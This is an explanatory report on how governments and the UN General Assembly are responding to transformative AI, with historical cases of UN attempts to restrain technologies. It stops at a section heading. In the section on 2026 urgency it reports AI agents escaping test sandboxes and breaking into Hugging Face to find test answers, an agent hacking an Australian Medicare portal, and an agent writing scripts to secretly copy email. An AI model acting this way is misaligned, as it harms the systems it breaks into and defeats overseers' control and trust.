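# How governments and the UN General Assembly are responding to transformative AI

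## What is at stake, and who is involved?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence able to change economies, security or science on the scale of the industrial revolution. During 2026 it became one of the main subjects at the United Nations, where governments disagree about who should govern it and how strictly. Some want binding international limits on the most powerful systems. Many poorer countries care more about getting access to the technology and a say in its rules, and they want the UN to play the central role. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, rejects international control. The UN has so far not chosen among these approaches, though its General Assembly, in which each of the 193 member states has one vote, has created a scientific panel and a forum for talks on AI.

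### What the term covers

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave the definition that most later writers start from. Writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, he called AI transformative if it brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. He admitted that this leaves a great deal to judgment, so he added a longer version, under which any one of these would qualify:

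- AI that could do, unaided, all the work of the human scientists behind a technology that then drives such a transition;
- AI that could perform the tasks making up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of its wages, at roughly the cost of hiring people;
- surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology with AI at its core that becomes the main driver of the transition itself.

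The last item matters for the UN because most UN work on AI excludes military use. Military AI could be transformative by Karnofsky's definition.

Karnofsky defines transformative AI by its effects, whereas related terms are defined by ability. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain. An AI system could be transformative without being either. Karnofsky's example is a system that reads the scientific literature, forms hypotheses and designs experiments well enough to speed up technological progress as much as the industrial revolution did, but lacks many other human abilities.

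Karnofsky reserved the term "transformative AI" for a kind of effect, but some have since used it for a level of ability. In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek describe a September 2025 conference at which they asked economists to assume a "country of geniuses in a data center", a phrase from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. They take this to mean millions of systems at least as capable as the brightest people, each working 10 to 100 times faster. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) defines the term by effects, as Karnofsky does, but splits them by size, from practically irreversible change in a single sector, such as warfare or education, to change on the scale of the industrial revolution.

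Nobody can confirm an effect of that size until it has happened, which is too late for a rule meant to prevent it. A definition by effects is good for saying what is at stake, but anyone drafting a treaty or a licence needs a test that an inspector can apply earlier. Political usage adds to the confusion. In September 2026 President Donald Trump told the General Assembly that "Super Intelligence" was a "much more accurate" name for artificial intelligence, and he hoped that other countries would adopt it, according to UNN's *World leaders want to strengthen oversight of AI* (2026). An American official who uses the phrase may therefore mean any kind of AI.

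### Why governments treated it as urgent in 2026

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks on their own. The length of the tasks they can complete doubles roughly every four to seven months, according to a preliminary report that the UN's scientific panel published in July 2026, covered in eWeek's *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause 'Catastrophic Harm'*. If that held for a year, agents would handle tasks three to eight times as long as at the start, and few legislatures work that quickly. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, told reporters that capabilities were outpacing "both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt", GDN Online reported.

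Hugging Face is a platform where developers store and share AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing its models' hacking skills in environments that it had tried to seal off from the internet. The agents got out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems, mainly to find answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. An internal alert led OpenAI to investigate on 19 July, and on 21 July it said publicly that its own agents were responsible. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to UN panel figures reported in Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face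 breach* (2026) draws on OpenAI's technical report to list several earlier warnings that the company missed or did not act on.

In an earlier breach that came to light later, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 19 June, Australian time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed the Australian agency at an address for public tip-offs, and staff found the email the next afternoon. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese then made it public from New York, where he was attending the General Assembly. The breach may be the first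 known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no sign that it had reached patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". But Albanese complained about the delay of almost twelve weeks between the intrusion and the first email.

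So the urgency rests less on harm already done than on a debatable inference about stronger systems. The UN panel found that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, which suggests that what happened in July was a security failure at one company and that better security is the remedy. But the panel also concluded that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had "all three" come together that summer in a real system. If he is right, tighter security would do little more than delay the problem. The evidence supports both readings to some degree, since the agents were running with weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products have.

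The Medicare agent was internal, and OpenAI never meant to release the research model that drove most of the Hugging Face attack. A law covering only products on the market would not have applied to either of them.

On 23 September the heads of leading AI companies warned the UN Security Council about AI. Amodei said that AI, if managed badly, "could be a risk to humanity as a whole" (AsiaOne, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026). On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though the agent never ran them (Hindustan Times, *'Significant loss of control'*).

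### The actors

The two states that matter most are the United States and China, which lead the field. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General until the end of December 2026, has warned that the capacity to turn AI into a weapon lies with two countries and a limited number of companies. CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) reports that at the Security Council in September, the American delegate opposed global governance of AI development, while the Chinese delegate called for limits and close cooperation. But neither Washington nor Beijing backed a call that month from leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries for mandatory safety measures on advanced AI, UNN reports.

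Among the other governments, the European ones tend to stress safety rules. France also wants independence from both leading powers, and President Emmanuel Macron has proposed that countries pool money for a shared open-source model. Most developing countries negotiate at the UN through the Group of 77 and China, a bloc whose delegates ask for fair inclusion in setting the rules. They have reason to. Lennon (2025), in *UN moves to close dangerous void in AI governance*, cites a UN count from 2024: 118 countries belonged to none of the significant international initiatives on AI governance, and only seven, all of them developed, belonged to every one. The gap in practical capacity is just as wide. High-income countries have about 500 teams able to respond to AI incidents and low-income countries have six, by the UN figures in Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei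 lumi”*. A government without such a team depends on someone else to tell it that an agent has broken in. (Australia, which is not short of experts, depended on OpenAI.)

Several UN bodies have a part, and their powers differ a good deal:

- The General Assembly can recommend measures to states but cannot impose them.
- The Security Council deals with threats to peace and can bind states, but the United States and China each hold a veto there.
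- The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 experts whom the Assembly appointed in February 2026. Its role is "scientific rather than regulatory", as UNRIC's *AI explained* puts it, and it covers only non-military AI.
- The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum in which governments, companies and scientists compare approaches. It first met in Geneva in July 2026 and meets next in New York in May 2027.

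The few companies that train the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are known as frontier developers. Guterres has argued that power is moving from states to such firms. Executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of the chipmaker Nvidia and of Meta want to press ahead, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. Hindustan Times remarks that the companies calling for a slower pace never seem to follow through. That is a little harsh, since OpenAI delayed some training runs after the July breach, though no outside body required it to.

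Armed forces buy from the same companies, so governments have a stake in the technology apart from regulating it. The UN's new AI bodies largely do not cover these purchases. *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the Security Council debated military AI in September 2025, and that the General Assembly held its own debate on AI the next day without discussing military uses.

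### The choices that separate the approaches

A government can restrain the development of AI or only its use. Rules on use, such as the ban Guterres supports on weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, apply to finished systems. Rules on development take effect earlier, for instance by capping the computing power used to train a model or by requiring permission to train it. Bengio asked the Security Council for licensing of frontier AI, as Stanciuc reported in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026). The summer's breaches are the best argument for his position, because the trouble began inside a developer's own training and testing. The main argument against it is that slower development postpones the medical and economic benefits along with the dangers, and a state that holds back while its rival does not may lose its lead. Developing countries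 also worry that limits would preserve the present distribution of the technology. At a summit on AI safety that the UN and Barbados held in Bridgetown in November, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, granted that AI was in some ways advancing faster than safety, but he wanted it to spread faster in the global South, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

Governments also differ on whether rules should be legally binding. A treaty binds only the states that join it, and one without the United States and China would miss most of the systems that prompted the alarm. Voluntary agreements are quicker to reach but easier to abandon. In September, technology executives convened by Trump signed an agreement that relies mainly on self-regulation. The Bridgetown summit sought common principles that each state could fit into its own system, not a treaty. Macron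 has suggested a middle course, making market access conditional on accepting the principles in the Paris Call for AI Security, which 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders have signed. This would put commercial pressure behind a text with no legal force, if the markets were large enough to matter to developers.

Governments still disagree about where rules should come from. The Group of 77 prefers the UN because it includes everyone, but that also makes agreement slow. A smaller group could move faster and might still contain every state with a frontier developer. The United States has said that it will work with "like-minded nations" and will not cede authority to international bodies, according to WTOP News' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). Britain plans to start work on global standards when it chairs the G20, the group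 of large economies, in 2027. Each state can also legislate alone, as Australia intends to do that year with an AI safety law. The Medicare breach suggests that national laws have limits, since Australia can punish an intrusion and harden its own websites but has little control over how an American company tests an unreleased model.

A government's position on one of these choices does not determine its position on the others. Russia, for example, wants the UN to have the central role, and it wants the technology shared widely and its development not slowed. A General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft along those lines in November. Some news outlets reported this in headlines as a UN decision, although the full Assembly was not due to vote until December. At the Bridgetown summit, Guterres asked member states to "begin discussions" on a common framework for managing AI risks, which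 he hoped they could agree on within a year.

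## What can the General Assembly decide, and has it ever restrained a technology?

The General Assembly can only make recommendations to governments, but it can make binding decisions about the UN itself, such as setting the budget and creating new UN bodies. A resolution on AI could therefore set up an office with staff and a research programme without requiring any frontier developer to change what it does. The effect of a recommendation depends on what governments do with it. The Assembly has tried several times since 1946 to restrain a dangerous technology or practice.

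### The powers in the Charter

*Chapter IV* of the 1945 UN Charter gives the General Assembly a very broad right to discuss issues. Under Article 10, the Assembly may discuss any matter within the scope of the Charter and make recommendations on it to member states or the Security Council. Article 11 extends this to the principles of disarmament and arms regulation. Article 13 tells the Assembly to start studies and encourage the development of international law, and Article 14 lets it recommend peaceful ways to resolve any situation likely to harm friendly relations between countries. AI could come under any of these articles, but all four lead only to recommendations, which governments may lawfully decline.

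Two further limits apply to security questions. Article 11 requires the Assembly to refer to the Security Council any question that calls for action. Article 12 bars the Assembly from making recommendations on a dispute while the Council is dealing with it, unless the Council asks. In practice the Assembly reads Article 12 loosely and regularly passes resolutions on wars that are on the Council's agenda.

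The Assembly's decisions on the UN budget do bind members. It approves the budget and sets each member's share under Article 17, and under Article 19 a member that falls two full years behind on its payments loses its vote. But when the Soviet Union refused to pay for peacekeeping missions it had opposed, the Assembly avoided applying this penalty by holding almost no formal votes in its 1964 session.

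Article 22 lets the Assembly create whatever subsidiary bodies it needs, and the Assembly used this power to create the Scientific Panel on AI. Such a body cannot have powers over states that the Assembly itself lacks, so an inspectorate with a right to enter data centres would need a treaty or a Security Council order.

If the matter cannot wait for the annual session, a majority of members can have the Secretary-General call a special session under Article 20. In an emergency special session, the Assembly meets in plenary without first referring the matter to a committee, according to the UN General Assembly's *Rules of Procedure*. The Assembly created these emergency sessions in 1950 to take up threats to peace when a veto had blocked action in the Security Council. A resolution on the matter from either kind of session is still a recommendation.

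The Assembly can also ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on a legal question, under Article 96 of the United Nations Charter. In 1994 it asked about nuclear weapons. The Court replied two years later that using them would generally break the laws of war, but that it could not say whether this held when a state's survival was at stake. Advisory opinions are not binding, and no nuclear-armed state disarmed in response. The Court might give a clearer answer to a question about AI, such as whether a state is responsible for damage caused by an agent that one of its companies was testing, because the stakes would be lower.

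The Assembly also cannot vote itself stronger powers, because that would require amending the UN Charter. Two thirds of the members must adopt an amendment, and two thirds, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, must ratify it.

### From draft to vote

A resolution usually passes through these stages:

1. **Agenda.** The Assembly assigns each agenda item to the plenary or to one of six Main Committees, by subject. A session has about 170 to 180 items, according to WFUNA's *SGP26 GA Sim Handbook* (2026), a guide for students who simulate the Assembly. The plenary keeps 40 to 50 of them. The First Committee (disarmament) and the Second (economic questions) get 15 to 20 each. Committees may not add items of their own.
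2. **Draft.** One or more states submit a text in writing, and delegations normally receive it at least a day before they discuss it or vote on it. Most of the bargaining takes place in informal meetings beforehand.
3. **Committee vote.** The committee votes on amendments first, starting with the one furthest from the original, and then on the whole text. Any delegate may ask for a separate vote on a paragraph, so a state can oppose one line and support the rest.
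4. **Plenary vote.** The committee reports to the plenary, which votes again. It holds no debate on the report unless a third of those voting want one.
5. **Treaty talks, occasionally.** The Assembly can have a committee draft a treaty and then open it for signature, or it can call a separate conference. In either case a state has duties only if it chooses to join.

Every member state sits on every Main Committee, so the plenary seldom reverses a committee's vote. But it can, so a draft passed only in committee is not yet a UN decision.

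The two stages may also need different majorities. The committee part of the UN General Assembly's *Rules of Procedure* requires only a simple majority, whatever the subject. In the plenary, "important questions" need a two-thirds majority. These include budgetary questions and recommendations on maintaining international peace and security. Everything else passes by a simple majority, which is also enough to add new categories to the two-thirds list. A draft that received 60 votes for and 40 against at both stages would pass in committee but fail in the plenary if the Assembly treated it as an important question. A tied vote defeats a draft in committee, whereas the plenary votes again within 48 hours.

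Abstentions do not count as votes cast, because both majorities are shares of the members "present and voting", meaning those who vote yes or no. In 2005 the Assembly adopted a declaration on human cloning by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. The text won 71% of the votes that counted, although only 44% of the UN's 191 members had voted for it. A text is therefore easier to pass if a government that dislikes it abstains instead of voting no. The only safeguard is that a majority of all members must be present.

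The General Assembly adopts many resolutions without a vote. Diplomats call this consensus, but it means only that no delegation cared enough to demand a vote. Some governments that let a resolution pass this way may not intend to act on it.

### What the Security Council can do

The 15-member Security Council has powers the Assembly lacks. Under Article 25 of the United Nations Charter, all UN members agree to carry out the Council's decisions. Once it has found a threat to peace, it may order sanctions, including a full or partial break in trade and communications. If those prove inadequate, it may use armed force.

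A decision of this kind takes nine votes, and any of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can block it by voting against it. By long practice, a permanent member's abstention does not block it. Permanent members cannot veto procedural decisions, so governments sometimes argue at length over whether a proposal is procedural.

In principle, the Security Council could declare some kind of AI development a threat to peace and order states to stop it. The Charter bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state, which a government might say includes its own AI companies, but it exempts the Council's enforcement measures. The nearest precedent is resolution 1540, which the Council passed unanimously in 2004. It requires every state to have laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists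 and other private groups. All five permanent members wanted that rule, and it placed no limit on their own arsenals. An order to restrain frontier AI would first affect two of those members, the United States and China.

### Five attempts at restraint

The General Assembly cannot compel anyone, but its texts might still change conduct when states able to enforce them want them to. This claim can be tested against past attempts to restrain a technology. UN records give these votes for the five best-known attempts, in the order for, against and abstaining.

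| Subject | Assembly vote | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy | 24 January 1946: 47–0–0 | A commission that deadlocked and closed in 1952 |
| Outer space | 13 December 1963 (principles) and 19 December 1966 (treaty text): both unanimous | A treaty in force since October 1967 |
| Driftnet fishing | 22 December 1989 and 20 December 1991: both without a vote | A worldwide moratorium from the end of 1992 |
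| Human cloning | 8 March 2005: 84–34–37 | A non-binding declaration |
| Nuclear weapons | 23 December 2016 (mandate for talks): 113–35–13 | A treaty in force since January 2021, without the nuclear-armed states |

### Atomic energy, 1946 to 1952

The Assembly's very first resolution, *Establishment of a Commission to Deal with the Problems* (1946), dealt with a new technology, five months after Hiroshima. Of the 51 members, 47 voted for it and the other four did not vote. It created an Atomic Energy Commission made up of the members of the Security Council plus Canada. The UN General Assembly's record (1946) of the meeting lists the proposals that the Commission was to make:

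- sharing basic science for peaceful ends;
- controlling atomic energy so that states used it only peacefully;
- removing atomic bombs from national arsenals;
- protecting states that complied, through inspections and other safeguards.

The American delegate pointed out at the time that the Commission "cannot compel action on the part of any State". Some delegations wanted it to better represent the whole membership and be more accountable to the Assembly, but none of them voted against it.

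The United States wanted an atomic energy commission under the General Assembly, where most members leaned its way, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. At talks in Moscow in December 1945, the Soviet Union agreed that the Assembly should create the commission but insisted that it report on security matters to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

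The American plan that followed was far more ambitious than anything now proposed for AI. An international authority would own or manage the facilities and materials needed to make a bomb, so that control would depend less on inspectors catching cheats. Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to negotiate, added "immediate and certain" punishment for violators that no veto could block. He presented the plan to the Commission on 14 June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty banning the weapons first, and only afterwards measures to check that states kept it. Baruch's plan let the United States keep its bombs until controls were working, whereas Gromyko's required it to give them up before anyone could inspect the Soviet Union.

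Soviet cables in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* suggest that Moscow's position shifted somewhat, although the Department of Energy's history says that in six months neither side showed the least inclination to shift. In October a Soviet scientific adviser warned that his country looked weak because it seemed to oppose any checking. In November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, got Stalin's approval to propose permanent international inspection. But the inspection was to operate within the Security Council system, where Moscow could use its veto, and Stalin had been running a crash programme to build a bomb since August 1945.

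On 30 December the Commission approved a report containing Baruch's main proposals by ten votes, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. In a cable home that evening, the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946) reported Gromyko's objection that removing the veto amounted to rewriting the Charter. The Soviet Union could still veto the report in the Council. A U.S. State Department telegram describes how American diplomats, who expected a veto by June 1948, planned to get around it. A friendly member would move that the Secretary-General simply send the Commission's reports to the Assembly, and the United States would argue that the motion was procedural and therefore could not be vetoed.

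In *Reports of the Atomic Energy Commission* (1948), adopted on 4 November, the General Assembly approved the majority's plan as the "necessary basis" for control and expressed deep concern at the deadlock. It also asked the six governments that had sponsored the original resolution to meet and see whether they had any basis for agreement. The following June, the Commission's working committee voted 8 to 2, with one abstention, that more study would not be useful until the six governments found such a basis, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb two months later.

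*International control of atomic energy* (1950) passed with 47 votes in favour, the same number as in 1946, but this time five Soviet-bloc states voted against. In January 1952 the Assembly replaced the Commission with a Disarmament Commission, according to Security Council Report's *A/RES/502 (VI)*.

The United States had the only bombs for most of this period and a dependable majority in the Assembly, but it could not put the plan into effect, because nothing short of war would have forced Moscow to accept it. Better drafting would probably not have helped. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. A recollection that late may be unreliable, but the date of the Soviet crash programme supports it. The case fits the claim if "able to enforce" means able to enforce against the state whose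 conduct is in question.

### Outer space, 1963 to 1967

The Assembly had much more success with space, mainly because both superpowers wanted the same thing. In October 1963 it called on states not to put nuclear weapons in orbit and welcomed statements by Washington and Moscow that they did not intend to. In December it adopted nine legal principles for space, in resolution 1962 (XVIII), after the two governments had agreed on the wording. Three years later it approved a treaty that combined the principles with the weapons ban. The treaty opened for signature on 27 January 1967 and now has more than 110 parties.

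One of the principles was a compromise between the Soviet Union, which wanted to reserve space for governments, and the United States, which wanted room for private companies. Companies may operate in space, but their home state must authorise and continually supervise them and is internationally responsible for what they do. This is close to a licensing regime for a private industry that hardly existed yet, and it deserves more attention in debates about AI.

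No state is known to have stationed a nuclear weapon in orbit. How much credit the Assembly deserves is uncertain, because missiles on the ground were cheaper and more accurate, so neither side was giving up much. The Soviet Union also came close to breaking the rule by building a missile that would enter orbit and come down before completing a full circuit. The American defence secretary said in 1967 that this did not violate the treaty.

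The claim fits this case only loosely. Nobody could enforce the rule against the two superpowers. They restrained themselves, and the rule depends on their continued interest in keeping it. In April 2024 the Security Council voted on a text reaffirming the ban, after the United States warned that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites. Thirteen members voted in favour and China abstained, but Russia vetoed the text.

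### Driftnets, 1989 to 1992

The Assembly's action on driftnets is the best evidence that its resolutions can change what people do. In the 1980s, fleets from Japan, South Korea and Taiwan fished the Pacific with nets tens of kilometres long, which caught dolphins, turtles and seabirds along with the squid and tuna. In December 1989, the Assembly adopted resolution 44/225, which recommended a moratorium on large driftnets on the high seas by the middle of 1992, except in regions where sound data showed that conservation measures worked. Observers then boarded the boats to count the catch. Two years later, in resolution 46/215, the Assembly dropped the exception and called for half the fishing effort to end by 30 June 1992 and the rest by 31 December.

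The fleets largely stopped. Japan had announced in November 1991, before the final resolution passed, that it would comply. The resolution was as non-binding as the atomic resolutions, but American law made the difference. Congress had already provided for import bans against countries whose fishing undermined conservation agreements. In November 1992 it passed the High Seas Driftnet Fisheries Enforcement Act, which cites the UN resolutions and closes American ports to vessels from countries that continue driftnet fishing on the high seas. Countries that sold fish to the United States therefore stood to lose money if they continued. Taiwan also ended its high-seas driftnet fishing, although it is not a UN member and had no vote on the moratorium, which suggests that it was responding more to American pressure than to the resolution.

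Even in the most favourable case, the willingness to enforce the rule varied with who was breaking it. Italian boats kept using long driftnets in the Mediterranean for years, and the American government was slow to punish an ally. In 1996, after conservation groups sued, an American court ordered the government to begin the sanctions procedure.

### Human cloning, 2001 to 2005

In 2001 France and Germany proposed to the General Assembly a treaty against reproductive cloning, which means creating a cloned child. Almost no government favoured reproductive cloning, but the Assembly split over whether the treaty should cover research too. The United States, Costa Rica and many others wanted to ban all human cloning, including the cloning of embryos for medical research. Britain, Belgium and others wanted to let each state set its own rules on research.

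Neither camp would accept a treaty limited to what they agreed on. Supporters of the full ban thought a narrower treaty would imply that research cloning was acceptable. In November 2003 the Sixth Committee, which handles legal questions, voted 80 to 79, with 15 abstentions, to postpone the matter. A year later, with rival drafts under consideration, the two sides gave up on a treaty and turned to a declaration. The committee approved it in February 2005 by 71 votes to 35, with 43 abstentions, and the full Assembly adopted it in March. The declaration calls on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". A government can read that as a total ban or as a ban on only the forms it considers incompatible with those principles.

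Britain voted against the declaration on human cloning and went on licensing research. The United States was the declaration's leading supporter, but Congress never passed a federal ban. The House of Representatives approved one in 2001 and again in 2003, but the Senate did not. No state moved to impose sanctions. No confirmed case of a cloned child has followed, but national laws and the difficulty of the procedure explain that better than the declaration does. The claim holds in this case, since the influential states were divided and nothing changed.

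Almost everyone opposed reproductive cloning, but the Assembly failed to agree on a binding ban because it tried to settle research cloning as well. Any AI text that joins a widely shared fear to a disputed rule risks the same outcome.

### The nuclear ban treaty, 2016 to 2021

By 2016 many states without nuclear weapons had tired of waiting for the nuclear-armed states to disarm. That October the General Assembly's First Committee voted to begin talks on a ban. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and Israel voted against, China, India and Pakistan abstained, and North Korea voted in favour. The full Assembly approved the talks in December. A separate conference then wrote the treaty and adopted it on 7 July 2017 by 122 votes to 1. The Netherlands, the only NATO member to take part, voted against, and Singapore abstained. The treaty entered into force in January 2021, after fifty states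 had ratified it.

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons bans its parties from making, holding, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. None of the nine states that have such weapons has joined. Britain, France and the United States said on the day it was adopted that they did not intend ever to join. The treaty therefore binds mostly countries that had already renounced nuclear weapons under earlier agreements.

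The treaty's supporters hope to make nuclear weapons shameful, so that voters and investors turn against them over decades. They never expected quick compliance. Some pension funds have stopped investing in the companies that build the weapons. The strategy may still work, but so far it has had no visible effect on nuclear arsenals. Of the five cases, this one supports the claim most clearly, because the voting rules let a majority adopt the treaty without the nuclear-armed states, and those states have not joined.

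### Why the Assembly can still matter

The Assembly's texts on driftnets and space helped powerful states do what they already wanted, though those states could presumably have acted without them. When the driftnet resolution was adopted, the United States was under attack for using import bans to protect dolphins. In September 1991 a panel of the GATT, the trade body that preceded the World Trade Organization, had found against its ban on Mexican tuna. The resolution made sanctions over driftnets easier to defend, because they would support a date and a standard that Japan itself had let the Assembly adopt, rather than just an American preference. In the space case, the Assembly gave the superpowers agreed wording that they could turn into a treaty in just over three years, and it brought in countries with no rockets before they had any reason to object.

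The space case also shows that the claim is too narrow, because restraint can follow when the restrained states accept it themselves, as well as when somebody they depend on insists. Five cases cannot prove even this wider claim, and they fit another explanation about equally well, which is that the two successes required states to give up little. A nuclear weapon in orbit did little that a missile could not do, and driftnet fishing was a small part of the Japanese economy. By contrast, the states that had the bomb valued it highly, and several governments felt the same about cloning research. The two explanations are hard to separate, since states tend to want restraint when they lose little by it. Restraining frontier AI seems likely to require them to give up a lot.

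The driftnet method would also be difficult to repeat. In 1992 the United States demanded restraint from countries that needed access to its fish market. In AI, it has much of the leverage but also most of the leading developers, so the pressure would have to come from China or from a group of large customers acting together. Macron's proposal to make market access depend on accepting safety principles comes closest to the driftnet method, with European and other buyers providing the leverage.

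## What has the General Assembly decided about AI so far?

In 2024 and 2025 the General Assembly adopted, without a vote, two resolutions of principles, a wider agreement on digital policy and a plan for two new bodies. Its members voted on AI twice in 2026 and split on the second vote. None of these texts would cap the capability of a civilian AI system or make a developer ask permission to train one. The Assembly has asked for even less restraint on AI than it once did on driftnets. Votes below are listed in the order for, against and abstaining.

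| Date | Text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 21 March 2024 | American-led resolution on safe and trustworthy AI | Adopted without a vote |
| 1 July 2024 | Chinese-led resolution on helping poorer countries build AI capacity | Adopted without a vote |
| 22 September 2024 | Global Digital Compact | Adopted without a vote, after a 143–7–15 vote to set aside a Russian amendment |
| 26 August 2025 | Resolution 79/325, creating the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue | Adopted without a vote |
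| 12 February 2026 | Appointment of the Panel's 40 members | 117–2–2 |
| 24 November 2026 | Russian-led draft on the work of the two bodies | Approved in committee only, 79–57–42 or 79–57–47 |

### Two rival sponsors, two easy agreements

The American resolution of March 2024 was the Assembly's first on AI in general. More than 120 other states, including China, co-sponsored it, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024). It applies only to non-military AI. The Assembly asked states to protect human rights throughout the life cycle of an AI system, including its design, development, testing and use. It also asked them not to use systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law, and to encourage developers to find and reduce risks before release.

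A government that took this advice seriously would have had reason to examine AI companies' internal tests, where OpenAI's agents escaped two years later. But the resolution assigned nobody to check whether governments had followed it.

China's resolution on capacity-building followed in July, with more than 140 co-sponsors, including the United States. Capacity-building is the UN's term for helping countries acquire the skills, equipment and institutions to use a technology. The Assembly asked richer states to help poorer ones with AI, and called for a "non-discriminatory business environment". China could cite that phrase against American limits on exports of advanced chips. The United States presumably accepted the wording because it did not mention chips and was not binding.

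Within four months, the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, each co-sponsored the other's resolution. This is weak evidence of better relations, because neither had to give anything up. The American resolution mostly described what the Biden administration was already trying to do at home, and the Chinese one asked for help but let each donor decide how much to give.

### The Global Digital Compact

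In September 2024, the Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact as an annex to the Pact for the Future. The Compact covers internet access, data, online rights and AI. Governments agreed to create a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI, and left the design of both to later talks. They also agreed to review the whole Compact at a high-level meeting in the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. The date of that review later became important in the dispute over the Russian draft.

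At the last minute, Russia proposed an amendment to the Pact saying that the UN should not intervene in matters within a state's domestic jurisdiction. The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African states, moved that the Assembly take no action on the amendment, and the motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea, Sudan and Syria voted with Russia. The Assembly then adopted the Pact without a vote, and Russia distanced itself from the result.

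Two years later Russia, itself on that short list, wrote and coordinated its own AI draft, which it presented as a way of carrying out the Compact. Three other governments on the list, Belarus, Nicaragua and North Korea, co-sponsored it. Russia may have changed its mind, or it may have concluded that the Compact's bodies would exist regardless and that it might as well help to steer them.

### The Panel and the Dialogue, August 2025

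Costa Rica and Spain led the talks on how the two bodies should work. The Assembly adopted the outcome by consensus as resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025. *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025), published by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes the consensus as a sign of "broad support from the international community".

The Scientific Panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years, and each year they summarise existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. They do no original testing and have no right to see companies' unreleased models. The Assembly also decided to hold interactive plenary sessions with the Panel up to twice a year. According to a United Nations transcript, Annalena Baerbock, then the Assembly's president, introduced the Panel's two co-chairs at one such briefing: Bengio and Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist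 and Nobel peace laureate.

Each session of the Global Dialogue has a government segment, a presentation of the Panel's report and thematic discussions. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*, an explainer from a civil-society project on digital policy, sets out the timetable. The UN launched the Dialogue at an informal meeting in New York in September 2025. The first full session was to take place in Geneva alongside the UN telecommunications agency's AI summit, and the second in New York alongside the UN's forum on science and technology.

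The most important provision of the 2025 plan is that governments would start negotiating at the Dialogue's second session, in 2027. The co-chairs of that session are to hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas for international AI governance". They must take account of the summaries of earlier sessions, and the result feeds into the review of the Compact. Before then, in 2026, governments would hold discussions, and the only output would be a summary that the co-chairs write on their own responsibility.

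Groups of countries supported this plan for different reasons. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, called the text balanced but warned others not to mistake the bloc's "considerable flexibility" for a retreat on its priorities, above all help with building capacity. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, stressed the independence of the Panel and the place of non-governmental participants in the Dialogue. The United Nations' meeting summary, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, reports both statements.

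According to the same summary, the United States demanded a recorded vote that morning on a routine text about UN cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against it. It could have broken the consensus on the AI Panel by demanding a vote there too, but it did not, which is a small clue to its position.

### The first vote, February 2026

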